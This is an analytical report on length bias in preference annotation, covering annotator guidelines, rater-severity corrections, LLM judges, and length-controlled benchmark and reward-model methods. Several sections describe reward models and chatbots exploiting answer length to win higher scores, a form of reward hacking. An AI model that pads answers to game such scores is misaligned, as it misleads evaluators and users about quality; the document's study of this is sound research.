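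A maximum length can force students to cut useful development of their ideas. How much they lose depends partly on how the examination enforces the limit. If an IB student submits 4,400 words when the limit is 4,000, the rater ignores the last 400, however good they are. Another student with the same draft might cut 400 words of background and keep the conclusion. The second essay deserves some extra credit, since choosing what to leave out is part of writing well. But the difference in scores could be larger than the difference in skill, especially if the first student miscounted.

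The PTE rule is harsher for essays far outside the range but more forgiving just outside it. A 320-word essay loses one point, and the rater can still consider its conclusion. Under an IB-style rule with a 300-word limit, the rater would disregard the last 20 words, which might matter more or less than a point, depending on their content.

### Limiting length and telling raters to ignore it

A word limit can reduce the effect of length bias by making essays closer in length, while an instruction to ignore length is meant to reduce the credit raters give for it. If two essays are equally good, the longer one's advantage is the raters' credit per word multiplied by the difference in length. Suppose raters give one undeserved point per 100 words, and the essays are 150 words apart. The longer essay gains 1.5 points. A limit that halves the difference in length would reduce this advantage to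 0.75 points, as would an instruction that halves the raters' credit for length.

Telling raters to ignore length leaves students free to write as much as they need. But raters can follow that instruction only if they notice how length affects them, and they may overcorrect. A word limit doesn't depend on raters' self-awareness, but it restricts useful words as well as wasted ones. The choice is much the same for chatbot answers.

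A program can limit length and also tell raters to disregard it, but a limit alone does not imply that they should. Pearson's top level for development and structure calls for an argument "developed systematically at length." A rater who prefers the longer of two essays may therefore be following the rubric, even when both essays fall within the 200–300 words that earn full points for form.

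## What preference-annotation guidelines tell annotators about length

When people compare chatbot answers, they tend to prefer the longer one. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Some developers have published the guidelines they gave their annotators. These include entry tests, warnings about padding and a separate rating for wordiness, all of which resemble remedies from essay scoring. But no one seems to have published a measurement of whether any of these measures made annotators favor length less.

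### What the longer answers offer

Hu and colleagues also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest scores and the concise ones the lowest. The researchers concluded that reward models learn a preference for length from human annotators. But annotators may prefer detailed answers because they usually contain more information, rather than because they are longer.

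Another of their experiments comes closer to separating length from information. They pasted the same answer three times and had GPT-4 compare the result with a single copy. The tripled answer won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also tended to lose to ordinary answers of about the same length. GPT-4 thus passed a test similar to the padding exercise proposed earlier for essay raters. But few people would mistake a tripled answer for a thorough one, and human annotators might respond differently to subtler padding.

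Expertise doesn't seem to remove the preference for longer answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two models' answers to a medical question. The preferred answers were systematically longer. For 5,168 comparisons, the clinicians also rated both answers on safety criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. In 19.8% of these, the preferred answer had no advantage on any criterion.

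In the other 80%, the preferred answer was better on at least one criterion. Clinicians rated the answer they preferred as less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons and as more harmful in 4.0%. Ties were much more common, and in many of them both answers may have been safe. But the same clinician gave both the preference and the ratings, so a halo effect could have hidden some conflicts between them.

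The clinicians' choices followed length, clarity and completeness slightly more closely than accuracy and harmlessness (0.588 versus 0.551 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1). Elhassan and colleagues call the first group of features surface-level, but clarity and completeness were the clinicians' own judgments of quality, so this result doesn't show how much length mattered. More worryingly, about 50% of ratings of long answers recorded a failure on accuracy, compared with 24% for short ones. This may be partly because harder cases drew longer answers.

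### OpenAI's instructions and Hugging Face's version

OpenAI's instructions to annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mention length briefly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request. OpenAI asked them to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and its published instructions include "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as an example of helpful behavior.

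Under OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of its models, wordiness is a fault, but each annotator decides how long is too long. OpenAI had revised the instructions several times during the project, so the annotators who produced the training data may not have seen the same sentence about wordiness.

For the evaluation, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts. No question asked directly about length, but one asked whether the answer met any constraint in the request, which could include a word limit. Annotators then ranked the answers and could declare ties.

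OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how well their rankings agreed with its researchers'. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the screening made annotators more consistent. Neither figure measures how either group treated length.

A year later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, adapted OpenAI's instructions for its own comparisons. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) omits the sentence about long answers, and the written instructions include no scored examples or entry test. Annotators move a slider from 1 to 8 to show which of two answers is more helpful, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful."

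Under that definition, an annotator who likes long answers is correct to choose them, because the label records that person's taste. A problem arises only if the developer later treats the label as evidence of what other users want. The slider also has no midpoint. Annotators who consider two answers equal have to pick 4 or 5, a slight preference for one of them, and length could easily decide which they pick.

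### NVIDIA's separate rating for verbosity

In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA tried to keep length from influencing helpfulness ratings by having annotators rate the two separately, much as analytic rubrics separate development from grammar. The researchers worried that models trained on existing datasets could learn to prefer longer answers just for their length. They had about 200 annotators rate individual answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

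On the verbosity scale, annotators rate an answer's length without judging whether that length is good or bad. A 0 means the answer is as concise as possible, and a 4 means it is particularly long for what the user asked. A one-word "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, whereas a "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. An answer can get a 4 whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail."

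Annotators have to use other scales to record whether the extra words were useful. A fully correct answer must include every necessary detail. The definition of coherence rules out redundant information, but the descriptions of its five levels mention only things like clarity and contradictions. Annotators therefore have little guidance on how many points to deduct for repetition.

The annotators studied five example prompts, each with two or three scored answers that served much like anchor papers. In the published example, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A 15-word answer that copies the first sentence gets a 0 for helpfulness, while answers of 39 and 41 words get a 4. These scores are fair, but annotators could learn more about length by comparing a short, complete answer with a padded one. The other four examples may include such a pair.

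Annotators also took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. Verbosity correlated with helpfulness at only 0.26, compared with 0.85 for correctness. The 0.26 figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.62 correlation between length and score on the SAT, because annotators rated verbosity relative to the request instead of counting words.

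The other four ratings together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounted for about 73% (0.85²), so verbosity adds almost nothing once an answer's correctness is known. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a length bias. Correctness includes covering everything the user asked for, and a long answer may look as if it covers more. An annotator impressed by length could therefore have raised both the correctness and helpfulness scores.

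A separate rating for verbosity also leaves the developer to decide how much length is desirable. When Wang and colleagues used these ratings to control a chatbot's style, they asked for a 4 by default on all five qualities, including verbosity. A year later, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored slightly higher on a standard test than one trained on all five (93.0 against 92.4). A developer who drops the other four ratings keeps whatever length bias the helpfulness ratings contain.

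Annotators can also be told to judge whether an answer's length is appropriate. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a study in which crowd workers compared answers on helpfulness and verbosity, weighted equally. The instructions define good verbosity as neither too short to be helpful nor "unnecessarily long or repetitive." Although the study used NVIDIA's data, this definition is close to the opposite of NVIDIA's scale, on which longer answers score higher.

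The instructions are sensible, but the pay gave workers little reason to follow them. At one cent per comparison, a worker who spent 30 seconds on each would earn $1.20 an hour. That gives workers a strong incentive to skim, and length is one of the few things they can judge at a glance. Three workers judged each pair and the majority decided, but the vote would not help if all three skimmed in the same way.

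### The 2026 guidelines for research reports

The fullest public guidelines, and the most explicit about length, are for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They appear in an appendix to *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent and two universities. Sixteen annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports, and three of them judged each pair.

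Lv and colleagues warned annotators that longer reports are "not automatically better" and told them to count padding, repetition and irrelevant coverage against a report. They said headings, bold text and bullet points should matter only if they made a report more coherent or a better fit for the question. Annotators also had to check whether citations supported the claims next to them instead of just counting the citations.

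The reading procedure may have helped as much as the warnings. Annotators first wrote down what the question asked for, then read both reports in full before comparing them. An annotator who has listed the points a report should cover can check for them directly and has less need to judge by length. The guidelines suggested 10–15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flagged any judgment that took less than three. SAT raters, by contrast, spent two to three minutes on an essay.

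Annotators compared the reports on four qualities: alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence. They gave an overall choice and a short reason, but no separate scores for each quality. The researchers set no fixed weights because they wanted the labels to show how people balance these qualities in different cases. If the qualities favored different reports, annotators could break the tie by prioritizing alignment, then usefulness, then completeness, then coherence.

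Ranking completeness third limits how much a report can gain from coverage alone. But a longer report may also answer more parts of the question, which counts toward alignment. The guidelines also set no fixed weights, so an annotator who cares a lot about completeness can often choose the longer report and still follow them.

Before starting, each annotator judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' agreed choice on at least 16. They then discussed the task with a lead annotator. Someone guessing at random would have about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right, so the test is good at excluding people who make no effort.

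Like the essay certification rule described earlier, though, it could pass someone who favors length. If the longer report was better in 16 of the practice pairs, an annotator could pass by always choosing the longer one.

The practice pairs were probably easier than the real ones. Annotators agreed with each other on 71.4% of judgments in the main dataset, and someone who matched the researchers at that rate would have about a 28% chance of passing. The researchers chose difficult pairs for the main dataset by comparing the two best reports on each question. An annotator who ignores length when one report is clearly better may still rely on it when the two are close in quality.

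### Test questions with known answers

Lv and colleagues kept checking annotators after the practice test. Test questions from the practice set made up 5% of each batch, and the researchers paused and retrained anyone whose accuracy fell below 80% over 50 items. Essay programs check their raters in almost the same way.

This check is weaker than it sounds. With three judgments on each of 5,651 pairs split among 16 people, each annotator would make about 1,060 judgments, only about 50 of them on test questions. If the 50 items were all test questions, an annotator would be almost finished before the check could take effect. If they were ordinary items, only two or three of the 50 would be test questions, too few to measure accuracy. If the practice set contained only the original 20 pairs, annotators would also have seen each pair several times and might have remembered the answers.

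Test questions work better when annotators can't spot them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 90 people recruited online. Some test questions looked like ordinary comparisons but had a clear answer, while others contained an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option." Annotators who got every test question right were more accurate on the rest of their work than those who missed at least one, and the difference was larger when the test questions looked ordinary.

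Liu and colleagues also analyzed how paid annotators would respond to a bonus for passing a check made up of test questions. Annotators who know the rules can save effort by doing just well enough to pass, so adding test questions improves the check much more slowly than expected from ordinary statistics. Relying on length is one way to save effort, and it would lower an annotator's score only a little if the longer answer was usually correct in the test questions.

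That could easily happen, because Liu and colleagues recommend using a reward model to find pairs with a clear answer. On most of the datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human choice in more than 90% of the pairs it was most certain about. But all ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested scored detailed answers above concise ones. Such a model will probably be most certain about pairs in which the better answer is also longer. Human experts can remove bad questions from its selection, but they won't see the pairs it left out.

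The missing pairs may well include those with a good short answer or a long, padded one. The SAT's sample essays may have had the same gap. A developer could fill it by writing test questions, such as a complete answer paired with a padded copy of itself. The correct choice would be certain, even though a biased reward model might get it wrong.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Essay raters score each text on a scale, whereas a comparison shows only which of two answers an annotator preferred, and both may be poor. NVIDIA therefore let annotators mark a pair as having no valid answer, but most preference labels don't record how good the preferred answer was. Developers can learn from these labels which length people preferred among the answers they saw, but not whether chatbot answers in general are too long.

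Comparisons can produce more agreement than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. To recover an absolute scale, the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points, much like anchor papers in essay scoring.

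Comparisons probably agree more closely partly because they remove differences in severity. A severe annotator thinks less of both answers, so the severity cancels out. A preference for length doesn't cancel, because the answers usually differ in length. In the earlier equation, with weight *a* on quality and *b* on length, the first answer's advantage over the second is

*a*(*Q*<sub>1</sub> − *Q*<sub>2</sub>) + *b*(*L*<sub>1</sub> − *L*<sub>2</sub>) + random error

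When two answers are nearly equal in quality, length can decide which one wins. NVIDIA's annotators both rated and compared the same answers. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences in quality, but length could explain some of these preferences. The data are public, and checking how often the longer answer won in these pairs would help show whether it does.

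### Disagreement as error or taste

When two essay raters disagree, testing programs usually assume that at least one misapplied the rubric. Preference annotators may disagree because one was careless, or because one likes thorough answers and the other likes brief ones, and the usual agreement figures can't distinguish these cases. The table shows two hypothetical ways to get the 71.4% agreement that Lv and colleagues measured.

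| | Disagreement is all error | Disagreement is all taste |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clearly better report | 100% | 43% |
| How often annotators choose it | 83% | 100% |
| Other pairs | None | Half of people prefer each report |
| Two annotators agree | 71% | 71% |
| Three annotators all agree | 57% | 57% |
| One annotator gives the same answer twice | 71% | 100% |
| Best possible accuracy in predicting the majority's choice | 92% | 71% |

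Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical limit on how well any model could predict their labels. That is right if annotators disagree only because their tastes differ. If they disagree only because of errors, a model could do much better, because a majority vote of three people is more reliable than one person's judgment. Having annotators judge some pairs again a few weeks later would help distinguish taste from error, since people with stable tastes should repeat their choices.

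Taste seems to explain some of the disagreement between annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.50 for questions about law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. Lv and colleagues reviewed any batch with agreement below 0.4, so a batch of arts questions would often be reviewed even if every annotator had worked carefully.

A majority vote settled disagreements between annotators. About 42% of pairs split two to one, and the dataset labels these the same way as the unanimous ones. If two annotators prefer a thorough report and one prefers a concise one, the label records only that the thorough report won.

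NVIDIA's rule goes further and discards the minority's scores. In the 2024 dataset, three to five annotators scored most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result.

Suppose five annotators compare a long answer with a short one and give scores of −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, where negative scores favor the long answer. NVIDIA averages only the three closest scores, −2, −2 and −1, which gives −1.7 and rounds to −2. The label then records that the long answer is better and ignores the two annotators who preferred the short one. Averaging all five scores would give −0.4, which rounds to zero, and NVIDIA leaves such pairs out of training because they show no clear preference. The rule can favor a short answer in the same way, so it doesn't create a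 length bias, but it can strengthen one that most annotators already have.

NVIDIA also dropped pairs on which even the three closest scores were far apart. On a scale similar to the one above, agreement rose from 0.49 in the raw scores to 0.84 after these steps, and to 0.88 after NVIDIA removed the pairs with no clear preference. Agreement rose because NVIDIA had removed disagreements, along with about 30% of the pairs. The annotators hadn't become more consistent, although Wang and colleagues took the increase as evidence of good reliability. Some of the removed disagreements were surely mistakes, but others may have been between people who wanted detail and people who didn't, which would help a company decide how long its chatbot's answers should be.

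*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same rule on a dataset more than four times as large, and specialists judged the answers to questions about science and code. For code, the guidelines told annotators to check that an answer included enough explanatory comments. Comments make code longer, so some of the preference for length in the code data should be deliberate.

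### Whether a warning changes the labels

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of warning annotators about length. Such an experiment would give two groups of annotators the same answers but include the warning in only one group's instructions. The closest studies changed other things as well.

In the 2025 NVIDIA dataset, annotators from one contractor gave strong preferences more often than annotators from another. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to be more decisive. If so, training can change labels in ways the published guidelines don't show. But the two contractors also handled different languages and kinds of requests, and the comparison was not about length.

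Lv and colleagues also had language models judge the reports. The instructions for comparing two reports told the models not to let length influence them, but also to consider the "level of detail." The instructions for scoring reports one at a time mentioned detail but didn't warn about length. GPT-5 matched the human choice about 60% of the time in both cases. These results don't show whether the warning reduced length bias, because the tasks differed and matching human choices doesn't measure that bias. If the human annotators favored longer reports, a model that ignored length would match them less often.

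Companies may have run better experiments privately. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data. The guidelines those specialists receive may include unpublished remedies for length bias.

A public experiment could be small. If the longer answer won 60% of the time without a warning and 52% with one, 400 judgments in each group would probably detect the difference, provided that many annotators shared the work. That is less than 5% of the number Lv and colleagues collected.

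To check that the warning hadn't made annotators reject useful detail, the researchers could include some pairs in which the longer answer only adds padding and others in which it adds a necessary point. A good warning would make the padded answers win less often without affecting how often the longer answers with a necessary point win. A third group could judge a few padded pairs first and then see which ones they had misjudged, as the Massachusetts raters did with handwriting.

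## Correcting preference labels for raters and for length

Besides giving annotators guidelines meant to change how they judge, developers can correct the labels afterward with statistics or give annotators answers of similar length to begin with. Researchers have borrowed the many-facet Rasch model from essay scoring to adjust for severe raters. A separate adjustment, for length, estimates which answer would have won if both had been equally long. It has moved some chatbots many places up or down in public rankings, but it can't distinguish extra explanation from repetition.

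### Severe raters in a summarization study

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI published with a study of summarization. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

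The statistical model estimated each rater's severity and how much each one kept to the middle of the scale. Most raters were close to average, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10 was severe and also avoided extreme scores. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After adjustment for these rater effects, two models that OpenAI had trained on human preferences ranked above both T5 and the human writers.

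Correcting for raters seems to have changed a ranking of AI systems in this case, but the evidence is weak. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not get a single model of all 19 sources to work, so they fitted one for each. Each model compares raters only with others who scored the same source, so if one system got mostly severe raters, they could be treated as average, leaving its scores too low. The researchers describe no step that put the 19 models on a common scale, so some of the changes in rank may have come from differences between the scales. They call the work a proof of concept.

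Rater severity can distort a ranking only if some systems get harsher raters than others. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which would spread their severity evenly. But some summaries seem to have gone unrated, since 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten per article. A developer who has every rater score every system avoids most of the problem without having to model severity.

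The correction matters less for preference labels, where severity cancels out, than for separate ratings such as NVIDIA's.

### Language models as raters

Language models now do much of the rating, and they differ in severity far more than trained human raters do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them score 1,400 essays by American students. The study preregistered its hypotheses and analyses and fitted a many-facet Rasch model with the human scores as the zero point.

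On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a range of 219 points. On the American essays, the models' averages spanned 15–33% of the score range, while the two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of it. Comparing the widest gap among 11 models with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a like-for-like measure the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

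A developer who looked only at correlations would have missed this, because shifting every essay's score by the same number of points leaves a correlation unchanged. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56.

Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays as anchors, subtracting each model's average error on them from its other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. The correction cut that to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Having a model score an essay several times made its scores more stable but not much more accurate. Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced the halo effect, by about half in the cheaper models.

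Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changed which models agreed best with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but every change was small enough to be due to chance. The test could have missed small changes, and it ranked the models doing the rating, not the systems being rated.

If one model rates every chatbot, constant severity lowers all their scores equally and can't affect the ranking. Severity becomes a problem when the rater changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had. A company that switched raters from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two chatbot releases might think its new chatbot was much worse.

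A single severity figure does not fully describe a model. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about how hateful social media comments were, and compared the results with a scale built from 11,143 people's ratings, which *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) had already adjusted for severity. All nine models were more inclined than the median person to rate comments as hateful. But on the questions about violence and genocide, they generally gave lower ratings than their overall severity predicted. Reversing the order of the questions almost halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two adjacent answers.

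A scale estimated only from the models' answers still ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. The study had no AI systems to rank, because people had written the comments. The models' close agreement about violence was also misleading, because the thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order, a sign that the options did not work as a rising scale.

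Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 small open-weight language models gave 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, or 0.69 with only the three human experts and the larger language models included. The researchers were looking for ratings that remained surprising after adjusting for rater severity, not trying to re-rank the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. By their measure, 75% of the summaries were hard for the language models to rate on factual consistency with the article, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, people had more trouble than the language models. Subtracting a constant for severity can't correct errors like these, or a preference for length that all the raters share.

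### How training multiplied the preference for length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) showed why length needed its own correction. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of preference labels, then used each one to train a chatbot. With WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to general questions, the chatbot's average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

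The reward model scored the new answers higher, so Singhal and colleagues checked how much of the improvement remained among answers of similar length. Only 2% remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of AI-generated conversations and 53% on technical questions, where the answers had less room to get longer.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained with the reward model. AI raters chose the winners and may have favored length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot, those answers were even longer than the length-trained chatbot's but won only 48% of the time. Training for length had apparently also made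 the answers more descriptive.

### Estimating the winner at equal length

The usual correction adds length to the equation that predicts which answer will win. If *p* is the chance that chatbot A's answer beats chatbot B's, then

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub> + *γ* × (*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ (*L*<sub>A</sub> + *L*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *θ* is a chatbot's strength, *L* is the length of its answer and *γ* is the credit for length. Dividing the length difference by the combined length makes the gap between 20 and 40 words count for much more than the gap between 500 and 520. After estimating *θ* and *γ* from many comparisons, the developer sets the length difference to zero and calculates which chatbot would win.

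In an invented example, A always writes more than B, but by different amounts.

| Comparisons | A's words | B's words | Length difference in the equation | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 600 | 200 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Half | 300 | 200 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Estimate at equal length | – | – | 0 | 53% |

The log-odds are 0.85 in the first row and 0.41 in the second. From the second row to the first, they rise by 0.44 while the length difference rises by 0.3, so *γ* is about 1.47. Reducing the length difference from 0.2 to zero lowers the log-odds by 0.29 to 0.11, which gives A a 53% chance of winning, compared with its actual win rate of 65%. The adjusted figure depends on the pattern continuing down to equal lengths, which none of the comparisons had.

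Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a version of this method to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbots' answers to 805 requests with a fixed set of its own. Their equation included the difficulty of each request and gave very large differences in length little more weight than fairly large ones. The researchers also told several chatbots to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, to see how easily developers could inflate their scores.

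| Chatbot | Unadjusted: concise | Unadjusted: detailed | Adjusted: concise | Adjusted: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |

The adjustment also changed how the systems ranked. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight places.

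Adjusting for length raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on answers, and Dubois and colleagues treated the increase as evidence that the adjustment made the benchmark more representative of human judgment. But the Arena ranking had no length adjustment, so it could have contained a length bias too. The closer match suggests only that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than Arena's voters did.

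Arena soon made a similar adjustment to its own ranking. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group then behind the site, published *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

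Arena still publishes a style-adjusted text ranking. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user, andreferretti, pointed out that a recent Gemini model was missing from the data, and someone at Arena added it. Arena released its ranking software as open source in February 2026, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that it was still adding new models in October. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking, launched in 2025, that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

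### Removing the credit for useful detail

The adjustment gives length the credit for anything that tends to come with it. In the earlier equation for comparisons, raters give weight *a* to the difference in quality and *b* to the difference in length. Suppose longer answers also tend to be better, by *u* units of quality for each unit of length. The length coefficient then becomes

*γ* = *au* + *b*

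Setting the length difference to zero removes both parts of *γ*, which was 1.47 in the invented example. If A's extra words were all padding, *u* is zero and the whole 1.47 is bias. If A wrote more because some questions needed more explanation, *b* could be zero and A deserved all its wins. The adjusted figure is 53% in both cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an answer that is longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step.

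Developers could estimate *b* separately by having annotators compare answers that differ only in padding, as proposed earlier for essay raters. If the estimate were 0.5, subtracting only this part would reduce A's win rate from 70% to 65% on the questions with the longest answers and from 60% to 58% on the others. The overall rate would be 61%, much closer to the original 65% than to the fully adjusted 53%. Since padding tends to make an answer worse, the experiment would probably underestimate *b*, so the fair figure might be somewhat below 61%.

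The AlpacaEval test has the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues wanted a chatbot's win rate to stay the same when they asked it for more detail. But more detail can make an answer better, and a win rate that never changes with detail can't reflect that improvement. Mixtral's adjusted win rate stayed at 23%, perhaps because the extra detail didn't improve its answers, or perhaps because the adjustment hid the improvement. GPT-4 Turbo's rose by almost ten points, which could be due to leftover bias or to better answers.

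A short answer can also lose because something is missing, and adjusting for length may remove some of the penalty for the omission. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%, because the equation treated the losses as an effect of length and predicted that the chatbot would do well with full-length answers. The researchers reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2% by limiting how much length could explain. This limit reduces the gain from cutting answers, but the equation still doesn't measure whether content is missing.

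### Reward models that check length against the request

A ranking can be adjusted after the votes are in, but a reward model's length bias affects what the chatbot learns. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the request had little effect on which answer ordinary reward models chose. When the researchers replaced each request with the words "empty prompt," the models still chose the same answer in 88–92% of pairs. With the original requests, the models agreed with the human labels 56–64% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 60% of the time.

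An earlier method, ODIN, tried to make reward scores unrelated to length. Cai and colleagues object that length is sometimes part of quality, most obviously when the user asks for a certain number of words. They instead trained the reward model to compare an answer's length with what the request called for.

Suppose annotators preferred a 300-word answer to a 150-word one. The researchers add a 200-word limit to the request, then train the model to score the 300-word answer lower with the limit than without it, and the 150-word answer higher. Each comparison uses one answer with two versions of the request, so the model can't succeed by choosing the longer answer.

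To test the result, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each pair of answers twice, making the preferred answer the longer one in one version and the shorter one in the other. Ordinary reward models chose correctly 54–61% of the time, ODIN 56–68% and the new models 70–73%. A small chatbot trained with one of the new reward models wrote answers less than half as long as one trained with an ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval's requests, it won 44% of comparisons with the chatbot it started from, while the one trained with the ordinary reward model won 38%.

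These are good results, but the test favors models that ignore length. GPT-4o was supposed to lengthen or shorten answers without changing their meaning, so the extra words should have added nothing important. A reward model could do well on such pairs and still give too low a score to an answer that is longer because it includes a necessary warning. Pairs in which the longer answer adds a point the user needs would test for that.

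### Answers written to a length and pairs balanced by length

Developers can also ask both chatbots to write to a stated length, much as an exam sets a word limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests leave the expected length unclear and that stating it removes the ambiguity. An annotator can then count an overlong answer as a failure to follow instructions, rather than deciding how long is too long.

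The same paper tested whether the adjusted AlpacaEval score still depended on length. When the team asked one chatbot for answers of different lengths, the chatbot's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29%. The adjustment may have left some length bias, or the chatbot may have written better answers at some lengths than at others.

A length limit works only if chatbots can follow it, and Cai and colleagues found that models struggled with exact word counts. Training reward models directly on examples with length limits made them better at checking length but worse at judging quality.

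A length limit also affects which chatbot wins. Chatbot A might win 60% of comparisons with chatbot B at 400 words, where A has room to explain, and 45% at 100 words, where B is better at choosing what to leave out. Neither figure is the true win rate, so a developer would need to test several lengths that users want. These tests can't show whether a chatbot would be brief when it should be, because the request sets the length.

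Singhal and colleagues balanced their training pairs by length without changing the answers. For each size of length difference, the preferred answer was longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. They then measured how often the reward model matched held-out labels and how strongly its scores correlated with length.

| Preference labels | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: balanced | Correlation with length: ordinary | Correlation with length: balanced |
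|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Technical questions | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| AI-generated conversations | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed most of the correlation with length in two of the datasets, but it lowered accuracy in all three. Accuracy should fall somewhat if the held-out labels still favor longer answers. But on WebGPT the balanced model did little better than chance, so it had probably learned little about quality either. Adding extra training examples worked better, reducing the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy.

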